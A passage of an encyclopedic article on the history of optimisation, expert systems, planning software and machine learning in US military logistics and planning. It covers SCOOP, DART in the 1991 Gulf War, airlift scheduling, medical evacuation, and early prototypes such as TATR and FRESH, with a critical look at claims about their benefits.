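# Automated reasoning and machine learning in military planning and logistics, from transport scheduling to nuclear war plans

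## What do military planners ask of software, and which of it is machine learning?

Military planning means deciding how armed forces will carry out a task and which people, vehicles and supplies have to be where, and by when. Logistics is the part that deals with movement and supply. Armed forces have used computers for this work since the late 1940s, when the US Air Force began to mechanise its deployment and supply calculations. Since about 1960 they have also used them to match nuclear weapons to targets. Some of the programs solve systems of equations, some apply specialists' rules, and others search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Machine learning, which fits a model to data instead of following rules written by hand, came into planning later, and language models later still.

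Writers on the subject often call all of this software artificial intelligence, whether it follows hand-written rules or learns from data. The difference matters when the software produces a bad result. Someone can find and correct a faulty rule, but a learned model's error usually comes from its training data and its many fitted numbers, which leave a staff officer little to inspect for the cause.

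### From a mission to a list of cargo

A plan starts when a higher authority gives a commander a mission, such as securing a port and protecting relief convoys. The commander's staff drafts several candidate plans, called courses of action. One might land a large force by sea near the port, while another might fly a smaller force to an inland airfield and drive it to the coast. The staff compares them for speed, risk and the transport they would need, and the commander picks one. US forces do this in peacetime for contingencies that may never arise (deliberate planning). When a crisis occurs, they do it again at speed (crisis action planning), usually by adapting an existing plan. Mann (2003), a US Army colonel at the Naval War College, thought it unlikely in *Making the Joint Planning and Execution Process more responsive* that any deliberate plan would go into effect without changes to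 its forces, resources or transport.

Planners then have to turn the chosen course of action into a list of every unit and cargo in the plan. In the United States this list is the deployment data file, officially the time-phased force deployment data (TPFDD). Each entry gives an origin, destination, mode of transport and required dates. One entry might cover an engineer company and its bulldozers, ready to load at a home port on day 3, travelling by ship and due at their destination on day 25.

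Several organisations build the file together. As Mann describes it, the commander who will run the operation states what forces it needs, the armed services and supporting commands name actual units, and the commander validates the entries. US Transportation Command, which moves US forces around the world, then schedules the aircraft and ships. If demand exceeds what is available, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff settles the matter. At the time of Mann's paper, the standard in a crisis was to have a validated file for the first seven days of movement within seventy-two hours of receiving the mission. Flight schedules for the first four days were due within thirty-six hours after that.

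Everyone wants to know such a file's transport feasibility, which is whether the available aircraft, ships, ports and airfields can deliver everything in it by the required dates. Nobody can determine this by reading the file entry by entry, because each movement may look reasonable alone even when the whole plan is impossible. For example, the aircraft that carry the engineers on Tuesday may then be unavailable for the field hospital, and both movements may need the same parking space at the same airfield. A large plan has many thousands of entries that depend on each other in this way, and changing one date can affect hundreds of others.

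The dates in the file do change. Before US troops went to Somalia in 1992, Army planners had put a lot of work into building the file when subordinate commands changed their units' deployment dates wholesale. The planners then had to make hundreds of hurried corrections to keep people, equipment and aircraft in sequence. The Army also kept most of its deployment data under non-standard codes, and staff sometimes had to telephone, send faxes or look at the airfield to find out what was there. In the Kosovo campaign of 1999, political and operational pressures shifted bases from Macedonia to Albania, and planners had to rework much of the file quickly. For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Central Command abandoned the normal refinement of the file and requested forces batch by batch. General Peter Pace, then Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained that the process "could no longer support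 the decision making of the commander". The batches soon overwhelmed the team in Washington that handled them. All these cases come from Mann, who was arguing for reform and chose them accordingly. He also records that the Somalia and Kosovo deployments counted as successes, so they show how much work the file took more than any failure to arrive.

Part of that labour was clerical. The U.S. Army's *All According to Plan* puts the time to update and execute OPLAN 1003, the war plan for Iraq, at sixteen months. A major reason was that plans were scattered across Microsoft Office and PDF documents, and staff had to transfer the information into other systems. Much of what planners ask of software is therefore record-keeping. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes a web-based suite called Joint Planning Services whose main selling point is that planners can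 draw maps, write courses of action and brief them in one place, without version-control trouble. Such software needs no automated reasoning. The harder requests are to test whether a plan is feasible, find a better one, draft one from scratch, and forecast what a force will need.

### Mathematical optimisation

The mathematician George Dantzig spent the Second World War working on Air Force programmes with desk calculators. In 1946 his former colleagues hired him back to the Pentagon to find a faster way to compute a programme of deployment, training and supply, staged over time. A task force formed around this work in 1947 and later took the name Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimal Programs). According to INFORMS (2005), the professional society for operations research, Dantzig had stated his model by July 1947 and had a method for solving it by the end of that summer.

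The model is the linear program, which in the standard form given by Cottle (2024) in *George B. Dantzig* is to find the smallest z such that cx = z, Ax = b and x ≥ 0. Here x is the list of quantities the planner may choose, c holds the cost of one unit of each, A holds the amount of every resource each unit uses, and b holds the amounts available or required. The expression to be minimised or maximised is called the objective function. Planners before Dantzig had worked from ground rules about what a good plan looks like, and replacing those rules with one quantity to optimise was new in military planning.

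In a simple example of the method, a force needs 1,000 tons of cargo, 250 tons of it before any ship can arrive, and aircraft can lift at most 400 tons. Each ton costs ten units by air and one by sea. If a and s are the tons sent by air and sea, the planner wants to minimise 10a + s, subject to a + s = 1,000, 250 ≤ a ≤ 400 and s ≥ 0. The answer is 250 tons by air and 750 by sea, at a cost of 3,250. If the urgent cargo rose to 450 tons, there would be no answer, and the planner would know that the plan is not feasible with this transport. A problem with two quantities can be solved by hand. With hundreds of quantities, the constraints enclose a many-sided solid, and Dantzig's simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better.

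Computers of the time could solve only small versions. In INFORMS's *Air Force Salutes Project SCOOP* (2007), Saul Gass, a member of the project, recalled that in 1951 a government machine took eighteen hours to solve an Air Force deployment model of 48 equations and 71 variables. The Air Force's own UNIVAC, installed in the Pentagon basement the next year, could handle 250 equations and 500 variables. Yet SCOOP also ran models with about 900,000 variables, covering about 25,000 activities in 36 time stages. Alex Orden, another veteran of the project, explained that these were "triangular" models, in which each value follows directly from the ones before it, so the machine only had to calculate them in order. Such a model gives the consequences of a plan but does not look for the best one. In 1950, then, computers did the arithmetic for the Air Force's real planning, and optimisation came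 later.

Optimisation requires a number for every cost, capacity and requirement, and equations that roughly match how the world behaves. When Dantzig presented the work in 1948, the economist Harold Hotelling objected that "the world is nonlinear". John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that one should use the model only where its axioms hold. In a deployment they often hold only in part, because aircraft come in whole numbers and a second ship at a port with one berth must wait before it can unload. Later methods handle whole numbers but take more computing time. *Optimization of Transportation Requirements in the Deployment of Military Units* (Akgün, 2005) still treats the movement of units from scattered home bases as an optimisation problem, more than half a century after SCOOP. Uncertain inputs are a worse difficulty. Optimisation typically fails by producing an exact answer from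 the wrong numbers, and Cottle notes that Dantzig himself regarded planning under uncertainty as "the real problem".

### Expert systems, and the money behind them

Much of what a staff knows is not in the form of equations, and an expert system stores such knowledge as if-then rules, which programmers write from interviews with specialists. A naval staff might use the rule "If a ship's air-search radar is broken and its present task is air defence, then list the ships within two days' sailing whose radar works." The program compares its rules with the current facts, applies those whose conditions are met, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it can draw no new conclusions. It also needs current reports, because it can't apply the radar rule if nobody has entered the fault.

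*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) lists several of these programs, including a Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH) and an Operation Plan Generation Expert System (OPGEN). An advantage of expert systems is that a user can trace a conclusion back to the rules that produced it. However, they fail in situations that the specialists did not foresee, where either no rule applies or the wrong one does, and the program has no general knowledge with which to detect the mistake. Rules also go out of date as ships, weapons and procedures change, and a large set of rules becomes hard to correct without causing errors elsewhere.

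The Strategic Computing Initiative supported much of the work of that decade. It was a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. The programme aimed to achieve machine intelligence by advancing chips, computer architecture and artificial intelligence software together and then connecting them, with the armed services as users. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, tied the proposal to the Reagan administration's defence build-up and to worry in Congress about Japanese competition. The programme never achieved machine intelligence, but the two historians credit it with "some remarkable technological successes", and DARPA continued its stronger parts as high performance computing. The $1 billion also paid for chip production services, parallel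 computers and a self-driving vehicle, so it does not show how much planning software cost.

### Automated planning and scheduling

Whereas an expert system draws conclusions about a situation, automated planning builds a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a stated goal. The program takes a description of both and a list of possible actions, each with preconditions and effects. Unloading a battalion at a port, for example, requires that the ship be at the berth and the port be in friendly hands, and its effect is that the battalion is ashore. The program chains actions together until each precondition is met by the starting state or an earlier action. Scheduling software then assigns each action a time and a particular aircraft, berth or crew, so that no two actions use the same one at once.

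*Applying an AI Planner to Military Operations Planning* (Wilkins and Desimone, 1993) describes a prototype called SOCAP, which combined a general-purpose planner, SIPE-2, with a colour map display to quickly produce joint courses of action, which involve more than one armed service. DART, which US planners used for deployment schedules in the 1991 Gulf War, came out of the same decade of research.

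Such a planner can run out of time. Ten possible actions at each of twenty steps give 10^20 sequences, far too many to try, so people have to build in guidance about which ones are worth exploring. A more important failure for a commander is a plan that is correct only on paper. If nobody has recorded that the bridge outside the port cannot carry tanks, the software will route tanks over it, and every step will pass the program's checks.

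### Machine learning

SCOOP's linear programs, FRESH, SOCAP and DART were not learning systems, and neither was most of the well-known military planning software of the 1980s and 1990s. Even after a staff had used such software to plan a thousand deployments, it would have produced no better plans than at the start unless a programmer had changed it.

A machine-learning model starts as a formula with adjustable numbers. The developer supplies past cases with known outcomes, a procedure adjusts the numbers until the model's predictions come close to those outcomes, and the developer then tests the model on cases held back from the fitting. In logistics the natural use is forecasting, such as estimating how many pumps a squadron will need next quarter from flying hours, the age of the aircraft and past orders. Bella (2026), in *Transforming defense logistics planning*, argues for machine learning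 at the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's supply organisation. Federal News Network (2026) describes a forecasting tool that applies AI to pooled data from the armed services and from commands such as Transportation Command. It is meant partly to find in advance the points where the supply chains for food, fuel and clothing overlap, since a single disruption there would affect several kinds of supply.

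The hard part is getting suitable input data. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, a US Army War College study, stresses that training needs clean, structured data, while military data come in many formats and at several levels of secrecy. In 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was still recommending that US commands make the data their decision-support systems need available digitally. Even clean records are limited because most come from peacetime. Ten quiet years of spare-parts orders contain nothing like the first month of a war, but a model fitted to them will still produce a forecast for that month, in the same format as its good ones. If a planner feeds that forecast into an optimiser, the wrong figure becomes one of the fixed numbers in b.

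Language models are machine-learning models trained on text to produce text, including draft plans. Given a mission statement and a list of forces in ordinary prose, one can write a course of action without anyone first preparing equations, rules or action descriptions, which explains much of their appeal to staffs. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports experiments with one such tool, COA-GPT, at an exercise in California. The characteristic failure is a draft that reads like competent staff work but cannot be carried out. For example, a model can write a fluent sentence about an airlift, but it does not count the aircraft unless someone has connected it to a program that does.

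### Supporting a decision and taking it

Nearly all of this software enters service as a decision-support tool, which informs or recommends while a person decides. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff have stated since 2019 that even joint doctrine is advice and that the commander's judgement is paramount in all situations, and a scheduling program can hardly have more authority than doctrine. The alternative is delegation, in which the software's output takes effect without a person judging it on its merits. An organisation can choose this openly, for example by letting a stock-control system reorder cheap parts on its own. It can also begin delegating without choosing to, because judgement takes time and planning software exists largely to save time.

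Suppose a port closes on the second night of a deployment. The scheduling software rebuilds the flow and returns 2,000 changed entries, marked feasible. The officer on shift has an hour before the aircrews need their orders, and at thirty seconds an entry she would need almost seventeen hours to check them all. She reads the summary, checks a dozen entries for units she knows, and approves the rest. Perhaps the new schedule sends a fighter squadron to a different base while its maintenance equipment carries on to the old one, much as happened to diverted Air Force units in the Kosovo campaign. She will find out when the aircraft land. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Her case differs slightly, because she has no other evidence to hand and no time to look for any. The log will record that an officer approved the schedule,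 although she exercised no judgement on 1,988 of the entries. Software could rank the changes by importance and list the squadron first, but she would then be relying on a ranking she has no time to check.

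## What did planning software do in the 1991 Gulf War?

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and within days the United States began moving a large force to Saudi Arabia. This build-up was called Operation Desert Shield, and the war that followed in January and February 1991 was called Operation Desert Storm. US Transportation Command had to check whether the available transport could support each version of the deployment plan. During the build-up, it received a new program for this work, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART).

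DART is probably the most famous success in military planning software, largely because of a claim that it repaid 30 years of government spending on artificial intelligence. Its technical documents describe a more ordinary tool, a fast editor for the deployment data file linked to simulations that tested whether the file was feasible. Planners decided what to change in the file.

### Who built DART, and when

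Accounts differ on how DART came about. Hedberg (2002) writes in *DART* that a team at BBN, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, compressed an 18-month project into ten weeks. Three other companies, Ascent Technology, SRA and ISX, helped. The team's leader, whom Hedberg names as Kral, installed the system about halfway through the six months of Desert Shield.

Two reports from the developers give firmer dates and show that the project began before the crisis. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) is the system's official description. *The Common Prototyping Environment* (BBN, 1997) is the final report on a related project within the ARPA-Rome Planning Initiative, the research programme that included DART.

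| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 1989 | DARPA holds a workshop on applying automated planning to military transport | BBN |
| Early 1990 | BBN, ISX and Ascent start work on a demonstration system | BBN |
| 18 May 1990 | DARPA publishes Major Steve Cross's proposal for research on crisis action planning | Berliner and colleagues |
| 25 July and 3 August 1990 | The developers demonstrate how DART would work in use | BBN |
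| 13–17 August 1990 | First installation of DART at Transportation Command | BBN |
| 30 October 1990 | Transportation Command publishes its concept of operations for DART | Berliner and colleagues |
| 16 November 1990 | SRA completes a test plan, a test report and the first user's manual | Berliner and colleagues |
| Winter of 1990–91 | Planners use DART at Transportation Command and US European Command | Berliner and colleagues |

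The second demonstration took place the day after the invasion, so the idea cannot have been a response to the war. Hedberg's ten weeks still fit the record if they refer to the second stage of the work, after the August installation, when DARPA's contractors turned from a research demonstration to what Transportation Command needed for Desert Shield. Ten weeks before the November test report is early September. Planners therefore probably had a prototype in August and a version fit for real work around mid-November, roughly two months before the fighting began.

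The papers also show how hurried the work was that autumn. The test plan and the test report carry the same date. Transportation Command wrote down its requirements at roughly the same time as the programmers were writing the software. Berliner and colleagues present this as a deliberate method, rapid prototyping, in which users try each version and ask for changes. Their description of the finished system lists "None" under risk analysis studies.

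### What the older systems could not do

Before DART, planners worked on the deployment data file in a central database, the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System (JOPES), which they reached through the military's mainframe network. To test whether the transport plan was feasible, they ran the data through one of several separate simulation programs. Berliner and colleagues call this setup slow, laborious and badly connected, and say that the analysis gave rough estimates at best. After running a simulation, planners often waited days before they could change the plan in response. Berliner and colleagues write that creating or changing a deployment data file could "often take longer than the crisis".

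The developers were describing systems they hoped to improve on, but their description agrees with Mann's account of the later deployments to Somalia and Kosovo. Planners using DART still relied on JOPES. They copied the file from JOPES onto a Sun workstation, edited and tested it there, and sent it back over a direct link or on magnetic tape. The main change was that planners could do the analysis at their own desks without waiting for a computer centre.

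### Editing the file

A planner using DART started by choosing an operation plan and one of its deployment data files. The largest files had about 40,000 entries, so she filtered them by using menus to pick an attribute, a comparison and a value. For example, she could ask for every entry with more than 500 tons of cargo, travelling by air, with a latest arrival date before day 15. DART translated the request into a database query and listed the matching entries.

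She could then change one entry, or mark a group of entries and change their dates, ports or means of transport together. A map showed the ports and the routes between them. The program kept a list of the changes and could undo any that she had not yet made permanent. She could also assemble a new file by copying entries from old plans.

About thirty ready-made searches found common mistakes, including dates in the wrong order, units with more passengers than their authorised strength, journeys that began and ended at the same port, and cargo marked for air transport that was too big for any aircraft. The developers took these checks from existing JOPES error reports. Such checks catch entries that contradict themselves or the reference tables, but miss those that are consistent and wrong, such as a battalion with a plausible weight that leaves out half its trucks.

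### Testing transport feasibility

To test feasibility, the planner described the "transportation situation" in DART. She entered how many aircraft and ships of each type were available, how much they could carry, which ports they would use, and whether she expected the Suez and Panama canals to be open. DART could graph total requirements against total capacity as a rough first check, and she ran a simulation for a fuller answer.

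The wartime version simulated deployments with an existing military program, RAPIDSIM (Rapid Intertheater Deployment Simulator). By 1992 planners could also choose the Prototype Feasibility Estimator, which BBN and Carnegie Mellon University had made from another demonstration program. It gave very similar results. A simulation of this kind steps through the deployment in time, assigning waiting cargo to aircraft and ships as they become free. It calculates when each load will arrive and compares that with the required date. The planner then looked at graphs of deliveries, vehicle activity and the workload at each port.

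Here is a much smaller example of such a test, with invented figures. An airlift that can carry 400 tons a day must move three units. Unit A weighs 3,000 tons and is due on day 8, unit B weighs 2,000 tons and is due on day 10, and unit C weighs 4,000 tons and is due on day 25. If the aircraft carry them in that order, each unit's arrival day is the total tonnage up to and including that unit, divided by 400.

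| Unit | Tons | Due | Arrival, everything by air | Arrival, 1,000 tons of B by ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | Day 8 | Day 7.5 | Day 7.5 |
| B | 2,000 | Day 10 | Day 12.5 | Day 10 for the 1,000 tons sent by air |
| C | 4,000 | Day 25 | Day 22.5 | Day 20 |

The original plan fails because B finishes two and a half days late. A planner who checked only the totals would miss this, since the airlift can carry 10,000 tons by day 25 and the three units together weigh 9,000. The shortage occurs by day 10, when the plan requires 5,000 tons and the aircraft can have delivered only 4,000. Changing the order does not help, because flying B first would bring it in on day 5 but delay A to day 12.5. In general, an airlift like this one can meet its dates only if the tonnage due by each date is no more than the daily capacity multiplied by the number of days until then.

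Moving 1,000 tons of B to a ship and giving them a later date solves the problem on paper. The software can calculate the new arrivals instantly, but it has no basis for ranking this solution above several others that also pass. Sending 1,000 tons of A by sea would bring in the rest of A on day 5 and all of B on day 10. Raising the airlift to 500 tons a day would deliver both units by day 10 without a ship. The commander could also accept B on day 12.5. Choosing among these options requires someone who knows whether B can fight with half its equipment, which half it needs first, whether another operation has a better claim to the extra aircraft, and what may happen at the destination between day 10 and the day the ship docks.

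The revised plan is feasible partly because a person set a later delivery date for the 1,000 tons aboard ship, which would have missed the original one. If a tired planner changes that date just to clear the warning, without anyone asking the commander of unit B, the program will report success just as it would after a proper decision.

The answer also depends heavily on the figure of 400 tons a day, which the planner supplied. If crowded airfields reduce the real rate by ten percent, to 360 tons, A arrives on about day 8.3 and the flown part of B on about day 11.1, so a plan that was feasible at 400 tons misses two of its three dates. Berliner and colleagues seem to have had a related concern, since they warned that easier access to the data might create a need for more accurate and consistent data. They also expected planners to need more training in analysis once they needed less in operating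 the computer.

### How much faster was planning?

The developers give different accounts of how much time the software saved. Berliner and colleagues write that the delay between running a simulation and acting on its results fell from days to minutes. BBN reports that DART "was credited with" cutting routine plan analysis from three days to one.

Both figures can be true because they measure different things. The figure in minutes is the time for one cycle of changing the file and rerunning the model. A full analysis takes many cycles, plus the time people spend collecting data, discussing the results and getting approval, and a faster computer does little to shorten that work. The second figure is more useful for judging how much sooner a commander would have had an answer. It is also well short of the "orders-of-magnitude improvement in planning" that Hedberg credits to DART.

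The evidence for either figure is thin. BBN, which helped build the system, doesn't say who gave it the credit or how many plans were compared. The official description sets targets, such as editing a file of about 7,000 entries within six hours in a crisis and analysing three courses of action within two hours, but these show only what the developers were aiming for. A shorter analysis also doesn't prove that any unit reached Saudi Arabia earlier. Planners may have used the time they saved to compare more alternatives, which Berliner and colleagues list among the intended benefits. That could have improved the plan without getting units there sooner.

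### How much of DART was artificial intelligence?

DART came out of a research programme on knowledge-based planning, and its developers wrote parts of it in Lisp, then the usual language for artificial intelligence. Berliner and colleagues divide the system into four parts, which show roughly how much automated reasoning it contained.

One part of DART, plan processing, was the editor, a commercial Oracle database with menus and maps on top. Plan analysis consisted of the transport simulations and their graphs. External integration moved files between DART and other systems. The remaining part, plan generation, was supposed to turn a list of major forces into a complete deployment data file. It was the part closest to automated planning, but the developers had still not integrated it into DART in December 1992, almost two years after the war.

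Most of what planners gained from the software came from databases, graphics, simulation and better computers. It did not draft plans during the war, although its error searches worked like simple rules and its simulation made choices of a kind when assigning cargo to ships. DART's developers listed its major benefits as workstation hardware, an open design, a graphical interface, a set of integrated functions and a modern database. No part of DART learned from data.

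A supporter of the artificial intelligence label could reply that this boundary is too narrow, because research in the field has often produced tools that people later regard as ordinary computing. Waltz's *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in praise of federal research funding, lists the graphical user interface and object-oriented programming among the inventions of laboratories that focused on artificial intelligence. DART used both, so on this view it owed a good deal to the field even if it did little reasoning of its own. This is a reasonable argument about where the technology came from, but it does not support the idea that a machine planned the deployment.

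### Did DART repay 30 years of research funding?

The best-known claim about DART is financial, and its wording varies between sources. The earliest of four versions is in *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, a report to Congress by the US Department of Commerce (1994). According to the report, DART "reportedly more than offset" everything DARPA had spent on artificial intelligence research in the previous 30 years. The report gives no source or calculation for this.

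Two years later, *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996), the introduction to a volume of research from the programme that had produced DART, cited the Commerce report as the source for a stronger claim. It dropped the word "reportedly" and said that DART had repaid the whole US government's research investment, not only DARPA's. Waltz mentions only DARPA's investment and attributes the claim to DARPA. Hedberg attributes it to Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, and adds that the repayment took only "a matter of a few months".

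Reis is a plausible source of the claim. He told an interviewer for DARPA (2007) that he arrived as deputy director in the autumn of 1989, soon became acting director when his predecessor lost the job, and stayed as director until Thanksgiving of 1991. If he made the claim in office, he made it within about nine months of the ceasefire. He also recalled that the end of the Cold War had raised the question of what DARPA was for, and that a senior general had told him the most important thing it could do was reduce costs. A story about a program that saved a lot of money would have been welcome then, which is a reason to ask for the figures, though not evidence that the story is false.

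None of the four versions gives any figures, and no independent audit appears to have been published. The Commerce Department puts military spending on artificial intelligence research at about $125 million a year from 1989 to 1994, or about $500 million for 1990 to 1993 alone. That figure covers the whole Defense Department, and DARPA's share was smaller, but the claim covers three decades, so the savings would probably have had to be at least several hundred million dollars.

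Savings in planners' time could not have come close to that. If DART had done all the work of 200 planners for six months, at $400 a day each, it would have saved about $14 million. The rest would have had to come from the transport itself, such as from chartering fewer ships or flying fewer half-empty aircraft, or from assigning a dollar value to units' earlier arrival. Showing any of this would require knowing what the deployment would have cost with the old tools. That cost can only be estimated, and any estimate would depend on assumptions that the sources do not state.

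DART may also have affected only part of the deployment. The Commerce Department credits it with having "solved the logistical nightmare" of the move to the Saudi desert, and describes it as a tool to schedule all US personnel and materials going from Europe. BBN, which had an incentive to play up DART's role, says only that it assisted transport planning "for portions of this operation". DART reached Transportation Command in usable form when the build-up was about half over. The payback claim is best treated as an enthusiastic official's remark that others repeated with growing confidence. DART may well have been worth what it cost to build, a much weaker claim, but the sources do not give that cost either.

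### Scheduling the airlift

Even with a feasible plan, someone has to schedule the flights. For the Gulf airlift, the Air Force's Military Airlift Command did this with a different program, the Airlift Deployment Analysis System (ADANS), which Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed for it. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* (Hilliard, Solanki, Liu and colleagues, 1992) describes the system. ADANS used methods from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run large operations efficiently. Dantzig's work for the Air Force belongs to the same tradition.

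The invented example shows the difference between the two jobs. DART could treat the airlift as a capacity of 400 tons a day. If each aircraft carries 20 tons, that means 20 flights a day, and a scheduler has to assign each one an aircraft, a crew, a departure time, a place to refuel and a parking space on arrival. If five flights need the same refuelling base in the same hour and the base can handle only three, two must wait. Their crews may then exceed their permitted working hours, and the delay spreads to the next day's flights. A plan can therefore pass a feasibility test on daily tonnage and still be impossible to fly as scheduled.

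Over about seven months, the airlift carried roughly half a million people and half a million tons of cargo to the region, or more than 2,000 tons on an average day. These totals can't show how much ADANS contributed, because there was no comparable airlift without it. They do show that ADANS, a program from outside artificial intelligence, had a central part in the deployment. It produced schedules that crews flew, while DART helped staff judge and revise plans, but DART is the one remembered in histories of artificial intelligence.

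### Evacuating the wounded

Evacuating patients from the region went much less well. Under US doctrine, the Air Force was to fly anyone who needed long treatment to a suitable hospital outside the war zone, and the Gulf War was the first serious test of this. Kott, Saks and Mercer (1999) report in *A New Technique Enables Dynamic Replanning and Rescheduling of Aeromedical Evacuation* that about 60 percent of the patients ended up at the wrong destination. They were describing software intended to solve the problem, so they had an interest in showing that it was serious. The figure also doesn't show how many patients were harmed, since the wrong hospital may still have treated them properly.

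Medical evacuation is hard to plan because planners know so little beforehand. A deployment data file lists units whose size and location are known weeks ahead, but planners can't list casualties in advance. A patient with burns needs a free bed in a burns ward and an aircraft going there, and either can change while he is on the way to the airfield. If one office chooses the hospital and another schedules the aircraft, the patient can end up in the wrong country even if both offices do their jobs correctly. In 1993 the Defense Department told Transportation Command to combine the two functions.

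The next system, TRAC2ES, was a decision-support tool that planned hospitals and flights together and revised the plan as reports came in. The main difficulty in this kind of replanning is deciding how much of the existing plan to keep. When a ward fills up, a program could discard the plan and calculate the best new one. That might use the remaining beds more efficiently, but it could also send a dozen patients to different hospitals after their crews had received orders and their medical records had gone ahead. A program that changes as little as possible avoids this confusion, but its plan gets gradually worse with each repair.

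DART was also designed for replanning, but a human planner had to notice the problem, change the entries and run the simulation again. TRAC2ES was meant to work out the revision itself and present it to the staff, which saves time when patients are waiting.

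## Could software write the plan itself?

DART helped people check and edit plans they had written. From the 1960s on, other researchers tried to have software produce the plan, or at least propose most of it. Over about fifty years they built working prototypes. Several did well in tests, but few went into regular use.

### Learning to defend against missiles

One of the first attempts used machine learning, unlike most later planning systems. Callero's Stanford thesis, *An Adaptive Command and Control System Utilizing Heuristic Learning Processes* (1967), proposed that a computer decide which defensive missile to fire at which incoming ballistic missile in a general war. Callero argued that nobody could keep up with such an attack, so the program would have to make the decisions itself. Most later planning software only advised the people making the decisions.

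The problem is hard because a sensible shot now can weaken the defense later. Suppose a missile is heading for city A, and two defensive sites, D1 and D2, can both intercept it. If D2 fires first and misses, D1 can still try, so there are two chances to protect A. But if D2 is also the only site that can protect cities B and C, using its interceptors to defend A may leave B and C open to an attack a few minutes later.

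Callero's program listed the possible allocations at each moment and scored each one with a weighted sum of features measuring how much the allocation would weaken the defence. It then chose the allocation with the lowest score. For example, suppose the last available shot for a target worth 10 points succeeds three times in four. The expected loss is a quarter of 10, or 2.5. The trained program's weight for this feature raised that to about 3.5 points, which was normally enough to make the program choose a different allocation.

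The program learned these weights using a method that drew heavily on Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, which adjusted how it scored board positions as it played. Callero ran simulated attacks in which he had marked the right choice at key moments. Whenever the program ranked a different choice first, a training routine adjusted the weights to favour the marked one. The weights settled after roughly 70 training attacks. In an earlier version, the software had picked the key choices itself, but learning was slow and unstable.

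He then tested the program on an attack by 56 missiles against 17 targets, and compared it with the simple rule of firing whenever possible. The defence lost 37.5 percent of the value the attack could have destroyed under the simple rule, and 12.5 percent under the learned one. With the learned rule, the missiles hit only two targets, one of which the defence could not have saved because nine missiles attacked it and there were only eight chances to stop them.

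Callero assumed in this test that every defensive missile would hit its target, so that bad luck would not hide good decisions. When he let the missiles miss at realistic rates, the results rose and fell from one version of the weights to the next. He also recognised that the program could learn only from simulations, because no country was likely to gain practical experience of nuclear missile attack. Its performance in a war would therefore depend on how closely that war resembled the simulations. He suggested that the program might keep learning during the attack, but left this for later research.

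### TATR and the choice of airfields to bomb

By 1984 Callero was at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the US military, and had helped build a very different kind of program. *TATR* (Callero, Waterman and Kipps, 1984) describes an expert system that recommended which enemy airfields to attack, what to bomb on each one, and which aircraft and weapons to use. Its rules came from long discussions with Air Force targeting officers rather than being learned from data. It was a decision-support tool, because an officer could change anything it proposed and have it plan again.

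Many of the rules were simple. If more than 25 percent of the aircraft at an airfield stood in the open, TATR rated them an excellent target. If the share was between 20 and 25 percent, it rated them very good, and below 15 percent it did not recommend attacking them. The programmers wrote the rules in a language close to English so that officers could read and correct them. They kept rules from higher command in a separate file, which targeting officers were not supposed to change. One of these rules prohibited sending a certain type of F-16 against airfields more than 400 nautical miles away.

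To compare airfields, TATR estimated how many sorties, or individual aircraft flights, each one could launch in a day. The scarcest resource set the limit. If an airfield had enough aircraft for 110 sorties, munitions for 120, fuel for 100 and maintenance for 150, its limit was 100. Bombing the maintenance area until it could support only 105 sorties would not lower that limit, unless the bombs also destroyed aircraft inside. In one sample plan, TATR estimated that attacks on the first airfield would cut its daily sorties by 429, from 640 to 211. It ranked two others next, with cuts of 138 and 98. The developers warned that an officer might well reverse those two, because TATR counted all sorties as equal and 98 flights by one force could be more dangerous than 138 by another.

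TATR could also plan several days ahead. Unless someone entered a report of the actual results, it treated every planned attack as having taken place and done the expected damage. This was risky because, if bad weather kept the aircraft on the ground and nobody reported it, the next day's plan might treat an undamaged fuel store as three-quarters destroyed.

TATR was still a prototype when the project's last report came out in 1984. It used unclassified data from a training exercise and a simplified stand-in for the Air Force's calculations of bomb damage. Callero and colleagues wrote that the Air Force would have to link it to the real databases and damage programs before anyone could use it in a war.

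### The Pacific Fleet gets FRESH

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme gave expert systems a better chance of reaching users by building some of them with the commands that would use them. It planned five cooperating expert systems for the US Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The first, FRESH, tracked which ships were ready for service and recommended how to reassign the others when one broke down.

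The developers put their equipment in a room near the fleet's operations centre. According to the Good Science Project, an organisation concerned with research funding, the test system received the same data as the headquarters but was isolated so it could not affect real operations. Experienced officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. FRESH arrived in June 1986. That year an official who oversaw FRESH for the fleet told the trade press, "We're happy with what we are getting" (Marsh, 1986, *Guide to Defense and Aerospace Expert Systems*).

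Roland and Shiman write that by 1987 FRESH could do in ninety minutes what usually took the fleet's staff fifteen hours, and that the Navy was using it routinely to monitor its ships. This is better evidence than exists for most such programs, because it comes from a real user with live data. But the comparison measures only speed, and the historians do not report whether FRESH's recommendations were as good as the staff's or how often officers followed them.

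FRESH was also limited to choosing among known ships for known tasks, which is less than writing a plan. Work on OPGEN, the expert system meant to draft operation plans, did not begin until 1988. Roland and Shiman conclude that battle management succeeded and left the Navy with two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis, though many more had been intended.

The Army's counterpart, AirLand Battle Management, had a bolder goal. A corps staff, which directs several divisions, needed about three days to prepare a battle plan, and DARPA wanted to cut this to two hours. One expert system would help plan the movements of the corps, another would do the same for a division, and a third would plan artillery fire. The Army shared the cost from 1985 and was due to take over the project entirely by 1990. Roland and Shiman give no measured planning time to compare with the two-hour target.

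### How SIPE-2 and SOCAP built a plan

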